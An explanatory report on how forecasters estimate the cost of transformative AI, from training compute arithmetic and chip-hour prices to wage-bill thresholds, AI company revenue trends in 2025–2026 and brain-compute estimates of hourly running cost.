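# Estimating the cost of transformative AI from the labor it replaces and from the compute used to train it

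## What the cost of transformative AI can mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most of the work people now do for pay. It does not exist yet. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. Economists and forecasters estimate the cost of transformative AI because it affects when the technology could arrive and who could afford to build it. Some start from labor and estimate what the work is worth, how much AI companies would have to earn, or what it would cost to run machines for as many hours as people work. Others estimate how much computation it takes to train such a system and what that computation costs.

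Estimates of the cost of transformative AI differ by a factor of about a hundred thousand, mostly because they measure the cost of different things. At the end of 2024, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) put the cost of training a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The think tank Bruegel (2024) expected that cost to reach billions by 2030, and expected the world's AI hardware to cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses a figure of about $20 trillion a year.

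### What counts as transformative

"Transformative AI" originally meant AI that brings about a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term this way in 2016, according to a draft survey of the economics by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024). Nobody can directly estimate the cost of such a transition, so estimators work out the cost of something narrower.

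The narrowest target in common use is remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer. Erdil forecasts its full automation. Korinek uses a slightly broader target, all the cognitive work people can do, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and requires that unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is equally strict, and its definition excludes an economy in which AI has completely taken over some essential tasks but not all of them. Moving the target from remote work to all work changes the cost as well as the date, because jobs like plumbing and nursing need robots, which an estimate of computing costs doesn't include.

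Other economists define transformative AI by its effect on output rather than by the tasks it can do. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, calls AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital together) to at least three to five times its historical average. If productivity had been growing at 1 percent a year, 3 percent would qualify. An earlier draft mentions other observers' much higher threshold of 30 percent annual growth in total output. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that once machines do all the essential work, output could grow as fast as the stock of computing, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. AI that meets the task test could therefore also meet the growth test, but productivity growth could triple long before machines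 do all the essential work, while most people still have jobs.

Even "most work" is ambiguous, because it can be measured before or after the economy adjusts to AI. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that more than half the people of England once worked in agriculture. Machines took over nearly all of that work, but nobody would say that farm machines do most of today's economically valuable work, because the economy moved on to other things. ParrotRobot would therefore count AI's share after the economy has adjusted. A commenter called robo disagreed, arguing that somebody in 1800 who asked what share of the modern economy is spent on farm machinery would hear a tiny number and wrongly conclude that the machinery had not mattered. Robo would measure by the value of the work today. Labor-based estimates generally use robo's measure, if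 only because statistics exist for today's wages and not for future ones. Erdil's sum, for instance, is the current pay for jobs that people could do from home.

### Training, inference and the price of arithmetic

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model does well on its training material. In inference, computers apply the finished weights to a task, such as answering a question or writing a program. Both consist mainly of simple arithmetic on decimal numbers, which is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second.

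Estimates of compute cost usually use Nvidia's H100 chip as their reference. According to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its economic model of automation, an H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or 10^18 FLOP per dollar of the purchase price.

Real chips fall well short of their top speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for this with a utilization rate, which they take to be 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training. Their conversion from arithmetic to money is

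cost = FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

with chips renting for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 30 percent utilization and $2 an hour. It needs about 93 million chip-hours, which 40,000 chips would supply in a little over three months, and it costs about $185 million.

Training a model is a fixed cost, like the research behind a drug, while running it (inference) is a recurring one. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, so developers train a model once however many people use it. But each running copy occupies chips and draws power for as long as it works. According to an Epoch AI essay on AI and increasing returns, leading models take tens of thousands of chips to train and a few dozen to run each copy.

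As use grows, the total cost of running the AI grows with it, while the cost of training is spread over more hours of work. Erdil puts the human brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, about the top speed of one H100, and expects the first systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing as the people they replace. Suppose, then, that each AI worker uses one H100 at $2 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. A million such workers cost $4 billion a year to run, and spreading the $185 million training bill over their first year adds nine cents to each hour. A hundred million of them cost $400 billion a year to run, and training adds less than a tenth of a cent to each hour.

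Developers can also shift spending between training a model and running it. Training for longer than the cheapest recipe requires can yield a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Developers can also spend less on training if the model then reasons at greater length or makes many attempts at each task. In a worked example in *GATE*, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP matches the ability of one trained with 10^31 by using a hundred times the normal inference. Even by combining techniques, developers can gain only about a few factors of ten, and no amount of extra running time makes up for a model that is much too weak for the task.

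Epoch AI's essay derives a formula from this tradeoff by assuming that twice as many copies do twice the work, and that 10^c times as much inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI's best guess for c is around 1, with considerable uncertainty. At that value, doubling both I and T quadruples output. A buyer therefore learns rather little from a low training cost alone, since the model may be expensive to run.

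### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less arithmetic. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If methods are now 2.5 times as efficient as they were in the base year, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 2.5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. In 2024, Korinek put the yearly growth in compute for leading models at fourfold and the growth in efficiency at 2.5-fold, which together increase effective compute tenfold a year.

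*GATE* defines the price of effective compute as 1/(H × S), where H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides and S is the number of effective operations that each actual operation is equivalent to. Doubling either halves the price. Better software has a wider effect because it also improves chips that are already installed, while better hardware helps only those who buy new chips.

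Using a single multiplier for software progress is convenient but may be misleading. Erdil, who has worked on measuring this progress, thinks the most important software advances help only large models. If so, the gain between two years depends on the size of the model. *GATE* lists the use of a single multiplier among its limitations.

### Four costs

The $185 million in the example is the cost of a final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Newspapers and regulators usually mean the cost of this run when they give a model's cost. It is the smallest reasonable figure for the cost of an advanced model, and it leaves out most of what the developer spent.

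Development cost is everything spent to create the model, including experiments, failed runs, data, salaries and the final run. Denain and Wu compared the computing part of this cost at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and 9.6 percent of that went on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese firms whose stock-market filings made the comparison possible. Computing for development therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs, before salaries. The sample is only three companies, and the estimate for each has wide error bars. Denain and Wu also note that a rival who already knows which ideas worked can skip much of the exploration and pay a fraction of the original cost.

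Company accounts are a poor guide to development cost because they mix it with the cost of serving customers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly as much each quarter on computing and infrastructure alone as it had spent on everything in 2025.

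Running cost is the price of the inference needed to do one hour's worth of a person's work. The example assumed it was $2. Running cost has no fixed relation to training cost, and FLOP measure it less well, because a chip's memory and its links to other chips also limit how many copies of the AI it can serve. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

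Fleet cost is the cost of enough chips, buildings and power to do the work of a whole workforce. A chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000. If one chip does the work of one person at a time, and the work can be done at any hour, about 23 million chips could do the work of 100 million people. At $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $700 billion. Chips to do the work of a billion people would cost about $7 trillion, excluding buildings and power. The world already has the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by Epoch AI's count, but they are being used for other things.

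The number of workers a given fleet of chips is equivalent to depends heavily on the model it runs. Jason Li's October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. A fleet can also cost more than its hourly running cost multiplied by the number of hours. A company that rents a few more chips pays the going rate, but buying hundreds of millions of them would strain the factories, and *GATE* assumes that the price of each chip then climbs steeply.

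Some descriptions of advanced AI assume a large fleet of systems. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, borrow the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and explain it as millions of systems, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. A trained model would fit this description only with a data center to run those systems.

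### The wage bill

The wage bill is the total yearly pay for a particular kind of work. Erdil estimates it at $20 trillion for remote work worldwide. It is an upper limit on what buyers would pay for AI that replaces existing work, not a cost of building or running that AI. An employer who can hire a person for $40 an hour will not pay $50 an hour for a machine that does the same job equally well.

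Actual revenue could be far below the ceiling. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes the price down toward the running cost, and customers keep the difference. The ceiling can also rise, because AI that does a job better than people can, or does work that nobody does now, may be worth more than any wage. It could also fall. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing can do all valuable work, and finds that wages converge on the value of the computing needed to do the same job. In that economy, wages limit the price of AI work at first but eventually depend on the cost of computing.

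### Which estimates measure what

| Quantity | What it pays for | When it falls due | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The computing that produces the released model | Once per model | Compute-based estimators |
| Development cost | Experiments, failed runs, data, salaries and the final run | Once per model | Compute-based estimators, less often |
| Running cost | An hour's worth of one person's work, done by machine | Every hour | Labor-based estimators |
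| Fleet cost | Chips, buildings and power for a whole workforce | Up front, and again as chips wear out | Labor-based estimators |
| Wage bill | The same work, done by people | Every year | Labor-based estimators |

Compute-based methods estimate how many effective FLOP it would take to train a system that reaches the target, then convert that number into dollars or a date. The result is normally the cost of a single final training run. Labor-based methods start from the work to be replaced and estimate its wages, the revenue AI would have to earn, or the machines needed to do all of it. *GATE* is unusual in tracking both compute and labor. In that model, training compute mainly determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many digital workers are available to do them. A country could therefore have a model capable of all remote work but too few chips to use it widely.

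## Estimates from the wage bill and AI revenue

Forecasters can compare the wage bill with AI companies' revenue. They pick a level of revenue that the companies could reach only if AI were doing most of the work, measure how fast revenue is growing, and calculate when it will reach that level. Forecasts made this way in 2025 and early 2026 give dates from the end of 2026 to the mid-2040s.

### Why measure AI in money

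Schubert points out in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) that AI progress has no natural unit, unlike climate change, which scientists can track by temperature. Forecasters have tried test scores, which depend on the choice of tasks, and comparisons between computers and brains, which depend on an analogy. Schubert thinks revenue requires less theory than either, because customers decide whether AI is worth paying for. A company can tune its model to do well on a test, but it can't get thousands of firms to keep paying that way. Schubert accepts that hype can inflate share prices and investment, which depend on expectations about the future, but hype is a weaker explanation for spending by people who use AI every day and can see what they get.

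AI revenue is growing quickly, and its natural target is the wage bill, the amount people now earn for the same work. Many people expect transformative AI soon because progress has been fast and little seems left to do, but Erdil objects that no test measures the ability to automate remote work, and that nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do all of it. Labor's share of the US economy also has a clear endpoint, but it has moved so slowly that its trend would put full automation a century or more away.

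### A threshold of $20 trillion

Erdil builds his threshold from US statistics. Workers receive about 60 percent of US GDP, the country's total yearly output. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages. Multiplying these gives

0.60 × 0.46 × US GDP ≈ $7.4 trillion a year

which implies a GDP of about $27 trillion. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so Erdil multiplies by four and gets roughly $30 trillion. He then cuts this to $20 trillion because in most other countries a smaller share of wages comes from jobs that people can do from home.

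That last step is a judgment, and it removes a third of the total, but it makes little difference to the date. If revenue doubles every year, it grows from $20 trillion to $30 trillion in seven months. The 46 percent is also rough, because Dingel and Neiman classified whole occupations. Their figure leaves out a nurse's paperwork and includes the parts of an office job that must be done in person.

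Before it listed its shares, Anthropic was likely to give investors a similar number, telling them that its market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). That is about the size of US GDP, and analysts thought it was as much marketing as math, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (2026). A figure like this is only a ceiling, so a forecaster also needs a trend to get a date from it.

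### Erdil's 20 years

Erdil takes his trend from NVIDIA, which publishes accounts every quarter. NVIDIA sells to big technology companies as well as to AI labs, so its sales cover more of the industry than any one lab's revenue does. In April 2025, a simple extrapolation of NVIDIA's growth reached $20 trillion a year in seven to eight years, around 2032 to 2033. That takes about seven doublings, roughly one a year.

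Since early 2023, though, NVIDIA's annualized revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thinks this is much too pessimistic, but he takes the linear trend as a sign that growth will slow, and his own forecast lies between the two extrapolations.

The arithmetic of a slowdown is simple. Suppose the growth rate falls by a fraction s each time revenue doubles. Each doubling then takes r = 1/(1 − s) times as long as the one before, and n doublings take

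T × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

where T is the length of the first. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take seven years with no slowdown. They take 26 years if the growth rate falls by 30 percent per doubling, and 127 years if it halves each time, as it does when revenue rises in a straight line. Erdil assumes about 30 percent. He adds that the exact figure doesn't matter to his conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. That is too strong. With a fall of 10 percent per doubling, the same sum gives about ten years.

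Some evidence supports a figure like Erdil's. Replying to Schubert, a commenter, JoshYou, quotes an analysis based on data from the investment firm ICONIQ. Once fast-growing software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rates tend to drop by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue, so Erdil's 30 percent is slightly generous. But JoshYou was arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had broken this pattern by growing more than 100 percent a year with revenue already in the billions.

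Erdil's main historical comparison is the dotcom boom. The worldwide revenue of internet companies grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, about one doubling a year. Growth then became ten times slower. Their revenue is still below $10 trillion, and Erdil counts at most two more doublings since 2000 after inflation, though his upper figure would allow nearly three. If the growth of the 1990s had continued, internet companies' revenue would have exceeded the world's total output before 2010.

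AI might avoid this because it could do the work of making more chips, power plants and AI. Erdil takes the possibility seriously, but he expects this feedback to begin only after AI has automated much of the economy. He also doubts that AI can speed up its own research enough to bring the date forward much. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years, or around 2045, and a separate comparison with the computing power of human brains gives a similar date. He estimates a 30 percent chance, roughly, that it happens within ten years.

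Erdil's use of $20 trillion as a target for NVIDIA's revenue is odd, because NVIDIA could earn that much from remote work only if employers paid AI companies as much as they now pay people and the AI companies passed all of it on to NVIDIA. If remote work becomes fully automated, NVIDIA's revenue will probably be far below $20 trillion when that happens.

### How much of the value AI companies keep

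Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different calculation in answer to Erdil. He used the revenue of AI companies instead of NVIDIA's, and he assumed that they would keep only 10 percent of the value their systems create. This share is the value capture. Work worth $20 trillion would then bring in $2 trillion. AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year at the time, and their revenue was tripling annually. The general formula is

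years = ln(threshold ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

and a hundredfold rise at threefold growth takes 4.2 years, which Greenblatt placed in late 2029. He gave the trend about a 30 percent chance of holding or speeding up all the way to $2 trillion, and he doesn't think highly of revenue extrapolation as a method.

The 10 percent share of the value that AI companies keep is a guess. If they kept a third, the threshold would rise to nearly $7 trillion, but the date would move by only about a year. Most of the gap between Greenblatt's and Erdil's estimates comes from their assumptions about the growth rate and whether it slows.

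The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, avoided the question of value capture by choosing a much higher threshold. At the end of 2025, it put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. That trend reaches $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits that the exercise is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually leveled off. It still gives the result some weight but relies more on tests of what AI can do.

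Thomas Larsen, another forecaster, considered only the leading company's revenue. Early in 2026 he noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion. His target is the point at which removing the AI systems from AI research would slow it more than removing the people. He expected the leading company's annual revenue to be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AI reaches that point. If its revenue were higher than that, the AI industry would probably account for most of the world economy, so Larsen thinks AI would already have met the target. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from $100 billion at the end of 2026 to $10 trillion at the end of 2028, but Larsen doubted that it would keep growing so fast.

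His thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred, but his dates are only two years apart. The choice of threshold matters less when revenue grows quickly. Raising a threshold tenfold delays the date by one year if revenue grows tenfold a year, by about two years if it triples each year, and by more than three if it doubles each year.

### What AI companies earned in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. It was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, according to a filing described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, but revenue would still more than quadruple in a year if it kept growing at 47 percent a quarter.

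Companies and journalists more often quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12 and adds the two. Ehsan reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) that the result was about $81 billion on October 31, up some 14 percent in a month. Four times the third quarter's accounting revenue is only $68 billion. The run rate is higher because sales were rising and it covers a later period. A run rate also swings with holidays, and Anthropic's can include money from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its rules. It is therefore less reliable than audited accounts, though revenue is still harder to fake than a test score.

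OpenAI hasn't published full accounts. Its revenue run rate was $40 billion in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). A report cited by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, put it at about $50 billion by the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's own expectations. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of a new model. Before that pause, revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

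NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended October 25, including $107.6 billion from data centers. It expected about $130 billion in the following quarter, as reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

| Company | Latest figure | As a yearly rate | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, accounts | $115.8 billion, quarter to October 25 | $463 billion | 103 percent in a year, 20 percent in a quarter |
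| Anthropic, accounts | $17.0 billion, quarter to September 30 | $68 billion | Twelvefold in a year, 47 percent in a quarter |
| Anthropic, run rate | October 31 | $81 billion | About 14 percent in a month |
| OpenAI, run rate | End of November | About $50 billion | Flat for two months |

### How the forecasts have held up

NVIDIA's growth has not slowed as Erdil expected. Its revenue doubled over the past year, and its annualized revenue rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter, about three times the straight-line trend he described. If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in early 2032, about the date his simple extrapolation gave. If growth instead slows by 30 percent per doubling from now on, revenue will reach $20 trillion around 2040, five years earlier than his median. If we use Greenblatt's $2 trillion as the threshold for NVIDIA, revenue that doubles every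 year will reach it in late 2028.

Greenblatt's trend implied AI revenue of about $110 billion a year by now, and the AI Futures Project's trend implied about $73 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together are at roughly $131 billion, excluding Google, Meta, SpaceX and all the Chinese companies. Both forecasts were therefore too low over their first year or so, but that period covers only a small part of the distance to either threshold.

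Larsen's tenfold growth has nearly held for a year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). At October's pace, it would pass $100 billion before the end of December. That would bring Anthropic into Larsen's range but would not show that AI meets his target. To reach the top of the range by the end of 2028, Anthropic would have to grow a hundredfold in two years. The company warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the weaker third quarter mostly on competition from better models and expected growth to pick up in the fourth. October's figures fit that prediction.

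The table below updates the forecasts to start from the latest revenue figures. The first three rows start from $131 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI together, and the last row starts from $81 billion for Anthropic alone. In the right-hand column, revenue doubles in the first six months, which matches 4.1-fold yearly growth. Each later doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, as in Erdil's slowdown.

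| Threshold | Doubling every year | Tripling every year | 4.1-fold every year | 4.1-fold at first, then slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion (Greenblatt) | Late 2030 | Mid-2029 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| $20 trillion (Erdil) | Early 2034 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2030 | 2041 |
| $100 trillion (AI Futures Project) | Mid-2036 | End of 2032 | Mid-2031 | 2061 |
| $10 trillion, one company (Larsen) | Late 2033 | Early 2031 | Early 2030 | 2039 |

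With steady growth, every date falls between 2028 and 2036. If growth slows, raising the threshold from $2 trillion to $100 trillion adds more than thirty years. The slowdown hardly changes the $2 trillion date, because that threshold is only four doublings away. The recent figures therefore support the claim that AI companies could earn $2 trillion a year by around 2030, but they are much weaker evidence for when revenue might reach $20 trillion or $100 trillion.

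### What the investment needs to earn

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, estimate that the big technology companies building data centers need $13 trillion to $18 trillion in revenue over ten years to justify their spending. They compare this with several independent estimates, which imply that the companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year in added AI revenue by 2030. That is five to six times their current AI revenue on the most generous definition, or growth of 50 to 60 percent a year. They expect AI to produce trillions of dollars in profit eventually, but not on that schedule, and they call the present boom a bubble.

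Their estimate is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's. If AI companies keep 10 percent of the value they create, replacing all the world's remote work would bring them $2 trillion a year, less than investors need by 2030. Unless the industry also sells something beyond the replacement of existing remote work, or keeps a larger share of the value, much of the investment won't pay off. With Erdil's figure for the wage bill, the break-even revenue is 12 to 15 percent of all pay for remote work.

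NVIDIA's revenue is a worse measure of what AI can do today than a lab's sales to its customers, because it reflects what chip buyers expect AI to earn later. NVIDIA's data-center sales, at a yearly rate of $430 billion, are more than three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or eleven times its annualized revenue. Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing, so part of what they invest returns to them as revenue. Ehsan notes that it's hard to tell how much of the demand for computing would exist without the investment.

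Losses at the labs give mixed evidence. According to Bernstein and Cummings, Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, more than twice as much as Uber in 2016. Anthropic was profitable in the second quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of about three cents per dollar of revenue in the third. Landymore reports that OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, roughly equal to its revenue.

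Share prices imply slower growth than any of the trend forecasts. When private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the price. Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, which raises the required revenue to between $540 billion and $700 billion if PitchBook's figures are scaled in proportion. Anthropic would reach that range by growing 60 to 70 percent a year, whereas tripling every year would take its revenue past $3 trillion by early 2030.

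### Revenue and ability can come apart

Revenue may lag behind what AI can do. Firms need time to test a new tool, reorganize work around it and settle who is responsible for its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI developers' revenue has grown extremely fast, while most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. So far, the effect on national productivity appears small. An AI able to do all remote work could therefore exist for years before companies earned close to $2 trillion from it. A developer might also keep its best system for its own research, where it would earn no revenue directly.

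Revenue can also be high when AI is less capable. AI that does half of every office job, and needs a person for the rest, might earn trillions once most firms have adopted it. A high revenue threshold guards against mistaking such AI for transformative AI only if revenue reaches the threshold quickly. If AI companies earned $10 trillion a year by 2029, there would have been little time to build products and reorganize industries around mediocre systems, so the systems would probably be very capable. The same revenue in 2040 would be much weaker evidence of capability, because it could come from a decade of slow adoption.

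### Competition and falling prices

Competition could also push the share of value that AI companies capture well below Greenblatt's 10 percent. If an hour of machine work sold for its running cost of $2 and replaced human work that costs $40, they would capture about 5 percent. AI could then do all the world's remote work for $1 trillion a year, less than half the revenue that investors need.

Some of this pressure is already visible. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more. OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn, which shows that a company can stop growing within months when rivals release better models. Open models, which anyone can download and run, could push prices down further. Carollo and colleagues found that fewer than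 6 percent of American consumers and businesses that use AI chose open models, but that their share was rising quickly among the heaviest users.

Low prices weaken revenue as a measure because the amount of work AI does could keep growing after revenue levels off. Someone watching only revenue might then conclude that progress had stopped. Physical measures, such as hours of work done by machines, would avoid this problem, but companies don't publish them. A forecaster who uses revenue therefore has to guess what share of the value of AI's work sellers capture. That share is unlikely to stay at 10 percent if scarce chips become abundant and many sellers replace a few strong ones.

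### What keeps the trend going

Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objects to extrapolation itself, because something can stop a trend before it reaches the projected level. Tesla would have taken over the world economy if its early growth had continued indefinitely. Bouchard argues that to know whether AI revenue will keep growing, a forecaster needs to know why it is growing and whether the technology will keep improving, and a revenue chart doesn't show either. The growth so far could have come from useful but limited AI or from an investment bubble.

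This is a good objection to the long-range forecasts, because Anthropic could hardly earn $10 trillion a year without AI that does a large share of the world's work. Anyone who predicts that revenue has already assumed that such AI will arrive, so the prediction isn't separate evidence for it. The objection has less force against forecasts of the next few doublings. JoshYou answered that growth like Anthropic's is nearly unprecedented for a company its size. JoshYou doesn't think this proves that transformative AI is imminent, but considers it strongly suggestive, and thinks it rules out the view that AI is only as big an advance as the smartphone.

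AI revenue equals the number of chips serving customers multiplied by the average revenue per chip. In 2025 Erdil estimated revenue per chip at about $10,000 a year for an H100 or its equivalent. That had barely changed since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so nearly all of the industry's growth had come from adding chips. Since then Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, while Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Anthropic must have obtained a larger share of the world's chips, moved chips from research to customers, or earned more from each chip. The first two have limits. Revenue per chip can keep rising only if the work becomes more valuable or each chip does more of it, and better models could make both happen.

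If earnings per chip stay constant and the number of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, Anthropic and OpenAI would together reach $2 trillion in annual revenue in late 2029 and $20 trillion in early 2032. Unlike an extrapolation of past revenue, this forecast depends on whether buyers keep paying for the chips, which observers can check in advance. Bernstein and Cummings doubt that buyers will recoup their spending in time, and if investors come to agree, growth will slow however capable the models are.

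## Estimates from the price of an hour of machine work

Forecasting from revenue requires guessing how much of the value of AI's work its sellers keep, but deciding whether to replace a worker does not. If AI can do the job, an employer saves money as soon as an hour's worth of the work costs less than the worker's hourly pay. To replace a whole workforce, companies also need enough chips to do everyone's work at once.

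Both conditions depend on how much computing it takes to match one person:

running cost per hour = FLOP/s to match one person ÷ FLOP/s that $1 an hour will rent

people matched = FLOP/s of all the chips ÷ FLOP/s to match one person

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $1 an hour rents 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Estimates of chip prices and chip numbers agree fairly well, but estimates of the computing power needed to match one person differ by a factor of a million.

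### A million dollars an hour

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate the cost of running a human-level system at about $1 million an hour. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an OpenAI engineer whose doctorate was on new kinds of transistor. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

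"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" sets the cost of human labor at $25 an hour. To match that, an AI's hourly cost has to include inference, a share of the training cost, and a robot body for jobs that need one. More than nine in ten of the world's workers earned less than $25 an hour. The figure is deliberately high to avoid winning the argument on a technicality about price, and because economic growth might make $25 a more common wage by 2043.

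The $1 million came from an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had counted about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. She assumed that each fires about once a second and does one FLOP when it fires, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had used several methods and got results from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised Cotra's figure 100,000-fold, to 10^20 FLOP/s. They multiplied it by 1,000 to account for the complexity of real neurons, since one research team had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behavior of a single cortical neuron. They multiplied it by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and it computes whether to fire even when it stays silent.

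The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, or 100,000 to a million H100s. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. At the top of the range, electricity alone costs about $100,000 an hour. To get from $2.5 million to $25 an hour, the cost would have to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better chips to supply one or two of the five orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's chips had been improving by about 27 percent a year in computing per dollar, which would make them 38 times better in 15 years, but chip executives expected progress to slow. The other three or four orders of magnitude would have to come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't know whether such AI was possible. They gave odds of 10 percent to each of ten ranges for the computing AI might need, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more.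 From these odds and their forecast for chips, they calculated a 16 percent chance of reaching $25 an hour by 2043. This was the least likely of the ten steps whose odds they multiplied to get a final estimate of 0.4 percent.

### What has happened to the gap

By 2025, AI cost less than human labor for work it could already do. The evaluator METR had people and AI models attempt the same software tasks, and Milkweed's *Compute as People* used the results to convert computing into an equivalent amount of human labor. More than 80 percent of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have charged at $144 an hour, or under $15 for an hour's worth of human work. In a separate test on AI research problems, an eight-hour run cost about $123, while human experts received about $1,855 for the same time. Milkweed puts the average AI cost of an hour's worth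 of expert work at about $6.

These figures are somewhat biased in AI's favor. The 80 percent figure excludes failed runs, and the research comparison gives AI and humans eight hours each but doesn't show that they achieved equally much. Even a tenfold error would leave the cost far closer to $25 than to $1 million.

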